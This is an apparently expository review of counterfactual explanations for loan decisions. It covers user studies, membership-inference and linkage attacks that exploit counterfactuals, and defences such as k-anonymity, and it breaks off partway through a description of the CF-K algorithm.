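Barocas and colleagues make a more basic objection to these measures, which is that people change features by taking actions, and one action can change several features or change them in unexpected ways. Their example is a lender that looks at income and length of employment. A refused applicant learns that a higher income would have been enough, finds a better-paid job and applies again. The new job has reset his length of employment, so the lender refuses him again. Had he stayed and waited for a raise, both features would have improved, and a smaller raise than he was told he needed would have been enough.

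The letter also didn't warn him what not to change, and he may not have known that his length of employment counted. A list of the features used would have helped too.

They object to scaling because the spread of a feature in a data set doesn't measure how hard the feature is to change. Scaling might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income in one lender's data and with $10,000 in a competitor's. In the loan example, suppose a rival uses the same approval rule, but its customers have a median absolute deviation of £20,000 for income and £1,000 for savings. The savings route is then 3 units long and the income route 2, so the rival would tell the same applicant to earn £70,000, though neither lender has asked her which change would be easier.

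A single target is also misleading for some models. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more, so an applicant could overshoot the target. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may learn nothing about how to get a cheap one. The lender chooses which of the two to explain.

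To choose a relevant explanation, the lender would need to know whether the applicant is ill, has a new baby or plans to go back to university. It could ask her or buy the information, but Barocas and colleagues call buying it "a privacy disaster". Their autonomy paradox is that a firm must intrude on a person's circumstances to give an explanation that respects them. They accept that people benefit from giving lawyers private information. But a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a legal duty to act in the client's interest.

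The lender could instead offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, or give her a tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues warn that this may reveal enough to reconstruct the model. Two boundary points determine the line in the loan model, so a single letter offering both the savings route and the income route would reveal enough to reconstruct it.

The paradox seems less severe if the applicant sets the limits herself. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people could state the largest change they would accept in each feature, and that the generator could treat these limits as hard constraints. She could rule out any increase in income without saying she is pregnant. The limits still reveal something about her, but much less than a search of her social media would.

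### What people learn from counterfactuals

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones by having people play a game about feeding aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and their pack of aliens then grew or shrank. Growth depended on the second plant, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of the fourth plant or at least four of the fifth. After every second round, players saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the closest better choice, while the other saw only choices that appeared in the training data, which was the study's definition of plausible. The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed data from 74 after excluding those who had rushed or not paid attention.

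Players who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds than players who saw the plausible ones, which the researchers had expected to help more. The groups found the explanations about equally useful and were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the difference.

This result is encouraging for privacy, because the counterfactuals taken directly from stored records were less helpful. But players had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, while a loan applicant has some idea of what a normal income is, so an unrealistic suggestion might confuse her more than it would a player.

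Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, used a more familiar subject, asking 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model. Each person received either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature. In the first 20 trials, people saw the model's prediction and then estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the next 20, people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it, and no group did significantly better than another. In the last 30, they chose between relying on the model and relying on themselves. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but only when all the features of the house were visible.

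The study doesn't establish that intervals beat single counterfactuals, because the differences between the kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that intervals are clearly superior therefore goes further than the results. The study also gives little reason to think that people who had seen 20 explanations understood the model, since they couldn't predict it any better than people who had seen none.

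Other experiments have been more favourable. Choudhury and colleagues report that in two experiments by Warren, Byrne and Keane, with more than 330 people, counterfactuals improved the accuracy of people's predictions compared with causal explanations or no explanation. In an earlier study, *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who saw counterfactuals were also more satisfied than those who saw causal explanations. The task may explain why Röber and colleagues' results were different. Guessing a price is harder than guessing one of two outcomes, and their model used ten features.

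### What people choose and how they rate it

In a pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 people imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and chose between two counterfactuals, or ways to qualify, in each of 20 scenarios. The researchers picked pairs in which ordinary proximity favoured one option and proximity with their own weights for difficulty favoured the other. People chose the option favoured by ordinary proximity in 64% of cases, so that measure predicted choices modestly better than the 50% expected by chance, and the weighted measure did worse than chance. Sparsity matched people's choices in about 69% of cases.

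The main study estimated separate feature weights for each of 41 people. In a first interview, each person chose one counterfactual from each of 25 pairs, and a statistical model used these choices to estimate how hard that person found it to change each feature. In a second interview, they chose between a counterfactual with better ordinary proximity and one with better proximity under their own weights. They chose the second kind 80% of the time. Many also had firm limits on how far a feature could change. One said that an income increase of more than 20% would require a new job, and another ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments.

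The researchers correctly predicted 27 of 32 further choices by combining limits and weights, but they had built the method from the same people's answers. The participants came partly from university mailing lists and knew that no loan was at stake. Still, the results fit the complaint of Barocas and colleagues that a data set can't show what is hard for a particular person. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima tested the same assumption on 362 people and, according to Choudhury and colleagues, found that people's willingness to accept a recommendation did not correlate with its proximity or sparsity.

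Difficulty also matters in people's ratings of counterfactuals. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed the answers of 196 people who had each rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility and trust, meaning the belief that the change would bring about the outcome. A lender could address feasibility by asking applicants which changes they can make, and trust by promising to honour the counterfactuals in its letters.

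However, the feasibility and trust ratings are people's opinions, not computed measures. The ratings may also reflect a single overall impression. When Domnich and colleagues left out feasibility and trust, the other ratings still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which introduced this set of ratings, likewise suggests that people grade an explanation as a whole.

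Liedeker and colleagues showed 85 counterfactuals to 167 people, who rated them on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged these ratings into one quality score and compared it with seven computed measures, including proximity, sparsity and closeness to the training data. Across all the counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1. The trust score compares a counterfactual's distance from real cases in the wanted class with its distance from cases in other classes.

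Combining measures hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and on average each kind did worse than guessing the mean rating. The study could reliably detect only large effects because each data set had at most 30 counterfactuals, but a measure meant to substitute for people's judgement ought to show a large effect.

The direction of the correlations is less certain than their size. On the mushroom data, numerical ratings fell as the number and size of the changes rose, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred smaller changes. But their questionnaire coded "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4, and they don't mention reversing the scale. If they didn't reverse it, a lower number means a better rating, and people preferred larger changes. The same doubt applies to the trust score.

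Proximity has the best support of the computed measures. It helped players learn in an abstract game, and it predicts choices fairly well when weighted by what the individual finds difficult. Sparsity matched choices about as often as unweighted proximity did, but neither reliably tracks ratings. The evidence for plausibility is mixed, and the game's results count against the version that uses real records. A lender can use computed measures to reject bad letters, such as those that are invalid or suggest becoming younger, but it shouldn't assume that a letter with a better score will help the applicant more.

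### Evidence on privacy-protected counterfactuals

No published study appears to have given people counterfactuals from a privacy-protecting method and measured what they understood or did. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) examine the trade-off between privacy, accuracy and explanation quality, but they judge quality by computed measures. *Where Privacy Belongs* (2026) proposes private counterfactuals for networks of linked records and uses public benchmark data, with no human subjects. Researchers who report that a private method keeps its explanations informative are therefore relying on measures that track people's judgements weakly at best.

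In a user study by Choudhury and colleagues, ten scenarios offered options that differed mainly in rounding, such as an income of $5,257.29 or $5,500. People chose the rounded figure 51% of the time, and one participant explained that they preferred "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". This suggests that rounding itself doesn't put people off. But the participants didn't have to earn the extra $243, as a real applicant would.

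The intervals that Röber and colleagues tested may protect very little privacy, even though they give a range instead of a point. A generator that searches for the closest range in which every value works will place one edge on the decision boundary. For our applicant, that could be "savings between £4,000 and £5,000", which reveals as much about the boundary as "savings of £4,000". A range that starts at a rounded-up figure would reveal less, but nobody seems to have tested whether people find it as helpful.

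### A test the lender could run

The lender could answer the question for its own letters with a randomised trial. One group would receive a plain refusal, another the exact letter and a third the protected letter, perhaps with savings rounded up to the next £1,000. Rounding would leave this applicant's figure at £4,000, so the trial should use applicants whose figures would change. Each participant would take on the circumstances of a refused applicant, including some that the lender doesn't know about, such as a planned change of job. The trial would then measure four things.

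- **Comprehension.** Participants say whether a slightly smaller amount of savings is certain to be enough, and whether the letter guarantees a loan next year. Someone with the rounded letter should answer that a smaller amount might be enough but that the letter doesn't promise it.
- **Prediction.** Participants guess the model's decision on new applications. An applicant with £50,000 in income and £3,000 in savings scores 2 and gets the loan. A participant who has read "savings of £4,000 would have been enough" as a fixed minimum will wrongly predict a refusal.
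- **Action.** Participants choose what to do over the next year from a list that includes saving, changing jobs, borrowing from a relative and giving up. The trial works out how each choice affects every feature.
- **Success on reapplying.** The lender runs the resulting application through its current model and through a retrained one. It also records how much more each participant saved than they needed to.

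High prediction scores can be bad for the lender, because a person who can predict the model's decisions on all kinds of applications has in effect copied it. The share of decisions they predict correctly is the same quantity as a copied model's fidelity. An applicant needs to predict decisions only for situations she might realistically reach. The trial should therefore score those cases separately, and the lender should not penalize a protected letter if people do worse on the rest.

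Success on reapplying is the best main outcome because it depends on the letter being understandable, feasible and still valid. Suppose 90% of people with the exact letter succeed, and the lender wants to notice if the protected letter reduces this to 80%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.9 · 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

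people, or about 200. If a quarter of them drop out or fail the attention checks, as in the alien game, the lender should recruit about 265 per group. With groups of 37, the average size in that study, the same trial would reliably detect only a fall from 90% to about 64%.

A lender that wants to adopt the protected letter has to show that it isn't much worse, and a small trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show this. The lender should decide beforehand how large a drop in the success rate it would accept. If both letters really have a 90% success rate, ruling out a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 140 people per group. Ruling out a drop of 5 points takes about 565 per group, or 1,130 in total, three times as many as Tominaga and colleagues recruited.

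## Testing whether counterfactuals reveal who was in the training data

The lender's list of threats includes a curious neighbour who enters a woman's details on the website and gets a refusal letter stating the savings she would need for approval. The gap between her savings and that figure may depend on whether her record was in the training data.

### Why distance can reveal membership

Suppose a lender looks only at savings and sets its decision boundary halfway between the highest savings of any past borrower who defaulted, £1,500, and the lowest savings of any who repaid, £4,500. The boundary is £3,000. Adding the record of a woman who defaulted with savings of £2,500 moves it to £3,500, because she becomes the defaulter with the most savings. A counterfactual explanation would therefore put her £1,000 short if the lender trained on her record and £500 short if it didn't.

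The record of a woman who defaulted with savings of £600 would not move the boundary, so she is £2,400 short whether or not the lender trained its model on her record. A neighbour who took every large shortfall as a sign of membership would pick her and miss the woman with £2,500. He needs to know how large a shortfall to expect for each woman if the lender had not trained its model on her record.

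A flexible model adjusts during training until it classifies most of its training records correctly and confidently, which tends to leave them far from the decision boundary. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that training records lie further from the boundary than other records. An attacker can estimate this distance from a single counterfactual.

### The membership game

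Pawelczyk and colleagues framed a test of this idea as a game between a model's owner and an attacker. The owner draws a training set from a population, trains a model, and flips a coin to decide whether to pick a refused person from the training data or from the wider population. The owner then generates a counterfactual for that person and gives the attacker both the person's record and the counterfactual. The attacker guesses whether the person was in the training data.

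The attacker sees one counterfactual per person and needs neither the model's score nor the person's true outcome. This is realistic, because an applicant normally gets one letter. But the game is generous to the attacker, who knows how the owner trained the model and generated the counterfactual and can draw more records from the same population, while the neighbour has only a few figures for similar people.

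The simplest attack sets one threshold τ for everybody:

guess "member" if c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where c(x, x′) is the distance from the person's record to the counterfactual. This attack makes the mistake described above with the woman who has £600. A likelihood-ratio test avoids it by asking how much more probable the distance would be if the person had been in the training data:

Λ = Pr[c(x, x′) | x in the training data] / Pr[c(x, x′) | x not in the training data].

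To estimate the top of the fraction, the attacker would have to train a fresh set of models for every person they want to test, each with that person's record included. Pawelczyk and colleagues considered this too expensive, so their attack estimates only the bottom:

1. Train several shadow models, which are imitations of the target built by the same procedure on the attacker's own samples.
2. Generate a counterfactual for the person from each shadow model and record the logarithm of its distance.
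3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these logarithms, and assume that they follow a normal distribution.
4. Choose a false-alarm rate. For 1%, the cutoff is e^(μ + 2.33σ). Guess "member" if the real distance is above it.

The attacker can reuse the same shadow models for every person. Suppose the woman with £2,500 has a median shortfall of £500 across these models, with σ = 0.25. The cutoff is then about £895, so the attacker would classify her as a member if her shortfall under the real model were £1,000. For the woman with £600, a median of £2,400 and the same σ give a cutoff of about £4,300, and her shortfall of £2,400 is well below it. The false-alarm rate will be close to 1% only if the shadow models behave like the real one and the normal distribution fits.

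The printed algorithm for the attack almost certainly has its two outputs swapped by mistake. In both the preprint and the version that Pawelczyk and colleagues published in 2023, it returns "non-member" when the distance is above the cutoff, but their threshold rule and their account of the experiments treat such a distance as a sign of membership. Anyone who programs the attack from the printed steps will therefore get its results backwards.

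### Measuring an attack's success

An attack usually gives each person a score, and the tester sets the threshold above which a person counts as a member. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members above that threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members above it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of non-members correctly classified, so guessing gives 0.5.

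The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An AUC of 0.35 doesn't mean the data are safe, because an attacker who reversed every score would get 0.65.

Average measures of an attack's success can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attacker tests 500 members and 500 non-members, recognises 25 of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The AUC and the best balanced accuracy are both 0.525 (for the AUC, 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.5), close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the attack has revealed the membership of 25 people. The TPR at 1% FPR is about 6%, six times what guessing would give. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore report mainly the TPR at low FPRs, and Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting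 it at 1% FPR and, where the sample allows, at 0.1% or lower.

Test samples are often too small to measure how many members an attack finds at a low false-positive rate (FPR). With 500 non-members, an FPR of 1% means five false alarms, and an FPR of 0.1% means half a false alarm. Even at 1%, the estimate is rough. If the tester sets the threshold at the fifth false alarm, an attack that guesses at random will still appear to find at least 2.2% of the members in about 6% of runs. To get ten false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%, a tester needs 10,000 non-members.

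The AUC is steadier but also has a margin of error. When there is no leakage, its standard error is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

where m is the number of members and n the number of non-members. With 500 of each, this is 0.018, so a single run will usually land between 0.464 and 0.536. Averaging five independent runs narrows the range to between 0.484 and 0.516.

### What the distance attacks found in 2022

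Pawelczyk and colleagues trained neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on three data sets: home-equity credit lines (HELOC), incomes from the 1994 US census (Adult) and hospital readmissions of diabetic patients (Diabetes). The owner and the attacker each had 5,000 records. The researchers tested counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' gradient search, from a random search that widens its radius around the person until a point flips the decision, and from C-CHVAE, which changes the person's encoding in an autoencoder. The table gives the AUC of the likelihood-ratio attack, followed by its TPR at 1% FPR.

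| Data set | Features | Training / test accuracy | Gradient search | Random search | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 100% / 67% | 0.583; 1.35% | 0.503; 3.72% | 0.679; 5.13% |
| Adult | 13 | 98% / 81% | 0.499; 1.58% | 0.510; 0.95% | 0.507; 1.34% |
| Diabetes | 42 | 91% / 53% | 0.505; 1.13% | 0.505; 1.59% | No counterfactuals found |

The attacks performed close to chance on Adult and Diabetes. On HELOC, they worked to some extent against all three generators, although AUC alone would not have shown this for random search. Calibrating the distance for each person did not always help. Against gradient search on HELOC, the single threshold did about as well as the likelihood-ratio test, with an AUC of 0.589.

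How much an attacker learns from a TPR of 5.13% depends on the share of candidates who are members. In the game, half of the candidates are members, and about 84% of the people the attacker names at that threshold were in the training data. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, that figure would fall to about 5%. The neighbour would then be wrong roughly 19 times out of 20, unless he had other reasons to suspect that the woman was a past borrower.

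### Why C-CHVAE reversed the signal

The HELOC result for C-CHVAE is the strongest in the table, and it contradicts the original intuition. Pawelczyk and colleagues had to guess "member" when the distance was unusually short to get it. With the usual rule, which guesses "member" when the distance is long, the AUC would have been 0.321.

The researchers suggest that the autoencoder is responsible. Profiles that such a model produces tend to lie closer to its training records than to other records. If the autoencoder has learned a customer's record well, it can rebuild that record closely, so her counterfactual starts out near her. It rebuilds a stranger's record less accurately, so the stranger's counterfactual is farther away even before the search changes anything. On HELOC, this effect apparently outweighed the tendency of training to push the boundary away from members. The explanation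 is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by training the autoencoder and the classifier on different people.

An attacker would not need to know this theory. They trained the shadow models, so they know who was in each one's data and can check whether members' counterfactuals are nearer or further away than non-members'. A tester should choose the direction the same way, before looking at the results for the real model. Choosing the better direction afterwards makes even a useless attack look slightly better than chance.

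### Overfitting, dimension and model capacity

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training records that don't hold for other people, making it more accurate on those records than on new ones. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes earlier work that attributed membership leakage from explanations to this gap in accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that their attacks work best when a model overfits and the data have many features.

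The results on real data don't fit this conclusion well. Diabetes had a larger gap than HELOC (38 percentage points versus 33) and almost twice as many features, yet the attacks worked on HELOC and barely at all on Diabetes. The evidence for the conclusion comes mostly from artificial data, where the researchers could vary one factor at a time.

One experiment used logistic regression, a linear model, trained on 5,000 artificial records with 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 7,000 features. As the number of features grew, test accuracy fell from 95% to 87%, while training accuracy rose from 96% to 98%. The gap between the distances of members and non-members widened, and the attacks improved. The likelihood-ratio attack even beat attacks that used the model's loss and the person's true outcome, which a distance attacker doesn't have. Once there were as many features as training records, simple thresholds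 on distance and loss outperformed the likelihood-ratio tests.

With neural networks, the researchers could separate the effect of the number of features from that of the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can learn. Larger networks leaked much more with 150 features, but not with 50. With 150 features, the distance-based likelihood-ratio test also beat the loss-based one against the largest network, which had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

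All these networks classified their training records perfectly, but their accuracy on new records was 8 to 9 points lower with 150 features and 12 to 14 points lower with 50. The networks with the smaller accuracy gap were therefore more vulnerable. Although a lender can treat a large gap as a warning, a small one isn't evidence of safety.

A typical credit model has tens of features rather than thousands, so the results on artificial data are of limited use for predicting how much it will leak. They are more relevant to a lender that feeds thousands of transaction details into a large network.

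### An attacker with only a pile of counterfactuals

The distance attacks need a counterfactual for the person the attacker is asking about, so a service that checks identities would obstruct them. Babaei and colleagues tested an attacker who never contacts the service. This attacker has counterfactuals that the service sent to other people and a small reference sample from the same population, and wants to know whether a given person, who may never have asked for an explanation, was in the training data.

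The researchers ran six attacks designed for synthetic data on the pile of counterfactuals:

- **Distance to closest record** gives people a higher score the closer they are to the counterfactuals. One variant also takes their distance to the reference sample into account.
- **Monte Carlo** counts the counterfactuals within a fixed radius of the person.
- **DOMIAS** estimates how common records like the person's are among the counterfactuals, and divides this by how common they are in the reference sample.
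- **Data Plagiarism Index** makes a similar comparison by counting how many of the person's nearest neighbours come from each collection.
- **Gen-LRA** measures whether adding the person to the reference sample would make the counterfactuals more probable.
- **LOGAN** trains a classifier to tell counterfactuals from reference records, and then applies it to the person.

Since the attacker doesn't know which attack will work best, the researchers combined them, for example by averaging their scores.

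For each data set, the researchers trained a model on 60% of the records, set aside 20% as a test set, and generated counterfactuals for people in the remaining 20%. The attacker had up to 10,000 of these counterfactuals and 500 reference records, and usually had to sort 500 members from 500 non-members. For COMPAS, the smallest data set, they used 500 people in total. The table shows the combined attack's AUC and its TPR at 1% FPR, averaged over five runs.

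| Data set | Records | NICE | DiCE-kdtree | DiCE, gradient | Wachter's gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,172 | 0.615; 1.1% | 0.624; 1.2% | 0.602; 1.9% | 0.694; 2.9% |
| HELOC (credit lines) | 10,000 | 0.515; 1.9% | 0.534; 4.7% | 0.491; 0.9% | 0.495; 0.9% |
| Adult (1994 incomes) | 48,842 | 0.514; 1.7% | 0.509; 3.1% | 0.512; 1.1% | 0.513; 0.7% |
| ACS income (newer census data) | 199,665 | 0.511; 1.5% | 0.510; 1.7% | 0.505; 1.8% | 0.513; 1.3% |

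Babaei and colleagues conclude that instance-based generators, here NICE and DiCE-kdtree, are more vulnerable, and that the attack does little better than guessing against perturbation-based generators. On the datasets other than COMPAS, however, only the AUC for DiCE-kdtree on HELOC falls outside the range that chance would usually produce. On COMPAS, the attack did best against Wachter's gradient search, a perturbation-based method.

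The TPRs support the paper's conclusion better than the AUCs do, especially the TPRs of the individual attacks. Against DiCE-kdtree at 1% FPR, the distance-to-closest-record attack identified 22.6% of members on COMPAS, 14.8% on HELOC, 8.2% on Adult and 4.8% on ACS income, where its AUC was only 0.507. The attack probably works because DiCE-kdtree takes its counterfactuals from the training data, so some members' own records are among them and the attacker only has to look for them.

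Averaging the attacks weakened this signal, reducing the true positive rate on COMPAS from 22.6% to 1.2%. Averaging makes sense for an attacker who doesn't know the generator, but a lender knows its own generator and should look at each attack separately.

A small number of counterfactuals can be enough for an attack. On HELOC with DiCE-kdtree, 500 counterfactuals gave the combined attack a TPR of 5.0%, and 2,000 raised it only to 6.1%. Babaei and colleagues write that the larger data sets need 5,000 to 10,000 counterfactuals for the best results, but their evidence for this is weak. On ACS income with DiCE's gradient method, the AUC rose only from 0.505 with 500 counterfactuals to 0.506 with 10,000.

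### Why COMPAS stands out

Babaei and colleagues attribute the attack's high scores on COMPAS to its small size, since models tend to memorise more of a small data set. But HELOC is only 1.6 times as large, and the same attack was close to chance there against three of the four generators.

The score for Wachter's gradient search is particularly hard to explain as memorisation. On COMPAS, its counterfactuals were an average of only 0.014 units from the records of the people who requested them, compared with 0.824 for DiCE's gradient method. The counterfactuals were therefore almost copies of those records, none of which came from the training set. They could reveal roughly where the decision boundary was, but it is hard to see how they could identify training members so well.

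The way the researchers selected non-members may explain the result. They checked that the non-members included no training records. COMPAS describes people with only eight features, and many of them have identical records. Each DiCE-kdtree counterfactual exactly matched about 3.5 training records, compared with about one on the other data sets. If the check removed everyone from the test set whose record matched a training record, it would have removed people with common profiles from the non-members but not from the members.

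A simplified case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of a population have common profiles that always appear in the training data, and the other half have unique ones. After the check, every remaining non-member has a unique profile, while half of the members have a common one. An attacker who guesses "member" for anyone with a common profile identifies half of the members with no false positives, and the AUC is 0.75. The attacker could learn which profiles are common from any sample of the population, so the attack would work even if the model leaked nothing.

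This would also explain why the generator that changed people's records least got the highest score, because its counterfactuals were the closest to an ordinary sample of the population. This hypothesis is easy to test. The researchers could train a second model without those members, generate new counterfactuals for the same people and run the attack again. If the AUC stayed near 0.69, the signal would have come from how the non-members were selected, not from the training data.

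### Which way the baseline ran

Babaei and colleagues found that their attack outperformed the distance-based likelihood-ratio test in nearly every case. The difference was most striking on COMPAS with DiCE-kdtree, where their attack's AUC was 0.624, 26% higher than the test's 0.495.

But 12 of the baseline's 16 AUCs are below 0.5, and the paper describes the baseline with the same swapped outputs as Pawelczyk and colleagues' printed algorithm, so that a long distance indicates a non-member. If the code also swaps them, the comparison is unfair to the baseline. On HELOC, the baseline's four AUCs are between 0.471 and 0.482, all below the range that chance would usually produce. Reversing the outputs would raise them to between 0.518 and 0.529, higher than the combined attack's scores against three of the four generators.

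Reversing the test would not fix every result, though. On COMPAS, the baseline's scores of 0.652 against DiCE's gradient method and 0.572 against Wachter's would fall to 0.348 and 0.428. The published figures are therefore compatible with either direction, and only the code can show which one the researchers used. Until someone checks it, the comparison is weak evidence that an attack using a pile of counterfactuals is more dangerous than one using a single distance. The pile attack's results against DiCE-kdtree don't depend on the baseline.

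### What the lender should run

The results above vary widely between combinations of model and generator, so the lender should test the combination it plans to release, including any rounding of the figures in its letters. It should set aside non-members at random before training. It should also treat duplicates the same way among members and non-members, for instance by removing everyone with a shared profile from both groups and reporting how many people this excludes.

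It should then run both distance attacks and each of the six pile attacks. The lender can use shadow models to choose the direction of the distance test and the best pile attack, so that it doesn't choose them from the final results. The threat still matters even if shadow models take too much computation for an attacker, because *XposedMIA* (2026) describes a distance attack on image classifiers that needs only a calibrated threshold and no shadow models.

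To measure how much the letters add to the leakage, the lender also needs to run the attack without them. The difference can be large. When Ezzeddine and colleagues added counterfactuals to a membership attack on EEG recordings, the attack's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%.

A lender with 1,000 suitable records can't measure a 0.1% FPR from one model. It could train 20 models, each on a random half of the records, which would give 10,000 tests of non-members. Each person would appear in about ten of these tests, so the margin of error would be wider than for 10,000 independent tests. The repetition would also let the lender see whether the attack keeps recognising the same people.

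The risk is higher for some people than for others. Oksuz and colleagues note that outliers and records that are hard to classify tend to leak more. Babaei and colleagues found their attack more successful on people near the decision boundary. For the lender, these are the people who narrowly missed approval, and it should report the test results for this group separately.

With 500 members and 500 non-members, an AUC of 0.53 in a single run is within the normal range for guessing. An attacker who recognised 30 of the members with certainty and guessed about the rest would also score about 0.53. The TPR at 1% FPR would distinguish the two, since this attacker would find about 35 members and one who only guessed would find about five. If both figures are near chance for every attack, the lender has good evidence that these attacks don't expose many of its customers. The test could still have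 missed one or two exposed people with unusual records, and a better attack might find more. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved a limit on every attacker in their game, but only for generators that satisfy differential privacy.

A lender could also be falsely reassured by running the wrong attack. In Babaei and colleagues' experiments, the distance test scored between 0.481 and 0.497 against DiCE-kdtree on all four data sets, and reversing the test would have raised the highest score only to 0.519. A lender that relied on this test alone could have approved DiCE-kdtree, even though it takes its counterfactuals from customers' records.

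## Keeping counterfactuals from exposing real people's records

When an applicant is refused, DiCE-kdtree can return an approved customer's record as a counterfactual. If the applicant can identify that customer, she learns everything else in the record. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) calls this an explanation linkage attack. Unlike in membership inference, the attacker already knows or assumes that a customer's record was in the training data and wants to learn its contents.

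The attack relies on quasi-identifiers, which are details that identify a person only in combination. Firms normally delete names and phone numbers before they train a model, but they keep details such as age, gender and town, which may help to predict the outcome. Other people often know these details or can look them up. *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) cites an estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of US citizens.

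### Ten customers and a refused applicant

Goethals illustrates the attack with a lender that has ten customers in its training data. Age, gender and city are the identifying details, while salary and relationship status are private. The last column shows the model's decision.

| Name (deleted before training) | Age | Gender | City | Salary | Relationship | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
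| Alfred | 25 | M | Brussels | $50,000 | Single | Refuse |
| Boris | 23 | M | Antwerp | $40,000 | Separated | Refuse |
| Casper | 34 | M | Brussels | $30,000 | Cohabiting | Refuse |
| Derek | 47 | M | Antwerp | $100,000 | Married | Approve |
| Edward | 70 | M | Brussels | $90,000 | Single | Approve |
| Fiona | 24 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Approve |
| Gina | 27 | F | Antwerp | $80,000 | Married | Approve |
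| Hilda | 38 | F | Brussels | $60,000 | Widowed | Refuse |
| Ingrid | 26 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Refuse |
| Jade | 50 | F | Brussels | $100,000 | Married | Approve |

Lisa is 21, single, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000. The lender refuses her a loan, and its counterfactual generator returns the nearest approved record, which is Fiona's. Lisa's letter says that she would have got the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Adding these changes to her own details gives a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. Fiona is the only customer who fits, so anyone with the letter and a list of the customers' ages, genders and cities can work out her salary. Lisa can also tell that Fiona is single, because the letter would have mentioned relationship status if theirs differed.

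Lisa found Fiona by chance. An attacker who wants Gina's salary could instead enter an invented application from a 27-year-old married woman in Antwerp, with a salary too low for approval. Gina's record would probably be the nearest approved one. This works only against customers the model approves, because a generator that explains refusals returns only approved records.

A version of NICE that copies one value at a time would often be safer. If Fiona's salary alone were enough to get Lisa approved, the letter would contain that salary but not Fiona's age or city, and nothing would tie it to her. *Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) warns about a riskier kind of generator than the one in the example, which lays out a path of several steps. Each step is a real record, so each can expose another customer.

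### How often counterfactuals match real records

Babaei and colleagues counted how many training records were identical to each counterfactual. The table gives the average number of exact matches per counterfactual.

| Generator | COMPAS | Adult | ACS income | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DiCE-kdtree | 3.45 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| DiCE, gradient | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
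| Wachter's gradient search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two perturbation-based methods practically never produced a real record. NICE did so often on COMPAS but almost never on HELOC, probably because of the number of features. NICE usually mixes the applicant's values with a customer's, and the result is much more likely to match a real record with COMPAS's eight features than with HELOC's 23.

One counterfactual can match several records, so these averages are not the share of counterfactuals that match at least one record. The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of that share. By that estimate, about one NICE counterfactual in ten on ACS income was a copy of a training record, and on Adult the share was between 25% and 76%.

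A counterfactual that exactly matches three customers can reveal the salary of all three, even if an attacker can't tell whose record the generator used. The three are identical on every feature, including private ones such as salary, so the attacker doesn't need to tell them apart if nobody else shares their identifying details. A counterfactual with a single exact match may be fairly safe if hundreds of other customers have the same age, gender and city. A lender should therefore also count the customers who share a counterfactual's identifying details.

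A membership test is a poor substitute for this count. On Adult, DiCE-kdtree returned training records, yet the combined membership attack had an AUC of only 0.509, perhaps because the generator never returned most members' records. Babaei and colleagues warn against treating a weak attack as a guarantee of privacy. The lender has the records, so it can check for linkage by looking for matches directly, without simulating an attack. It should also look for near matches, because a letter that gives Fiona's salary to within $100 exposes nearly as much as an exact copy.

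### Making a counterfactual k-anonymous

Goethals and colleagues propose to keep using real records but to blur the identifying details until at least k people in the training data fit them. Their algorithm, CF-K, does this separately for each counterfactual. With k = 3 and Fiona's record, it could work as follows:

1. Count the people who share Fiona's age, gender and city. If there are at least three, the record needs no blurring. Here there is one.
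2. List the approved records closest to Fiona's and pick one at random, for example Gina's.
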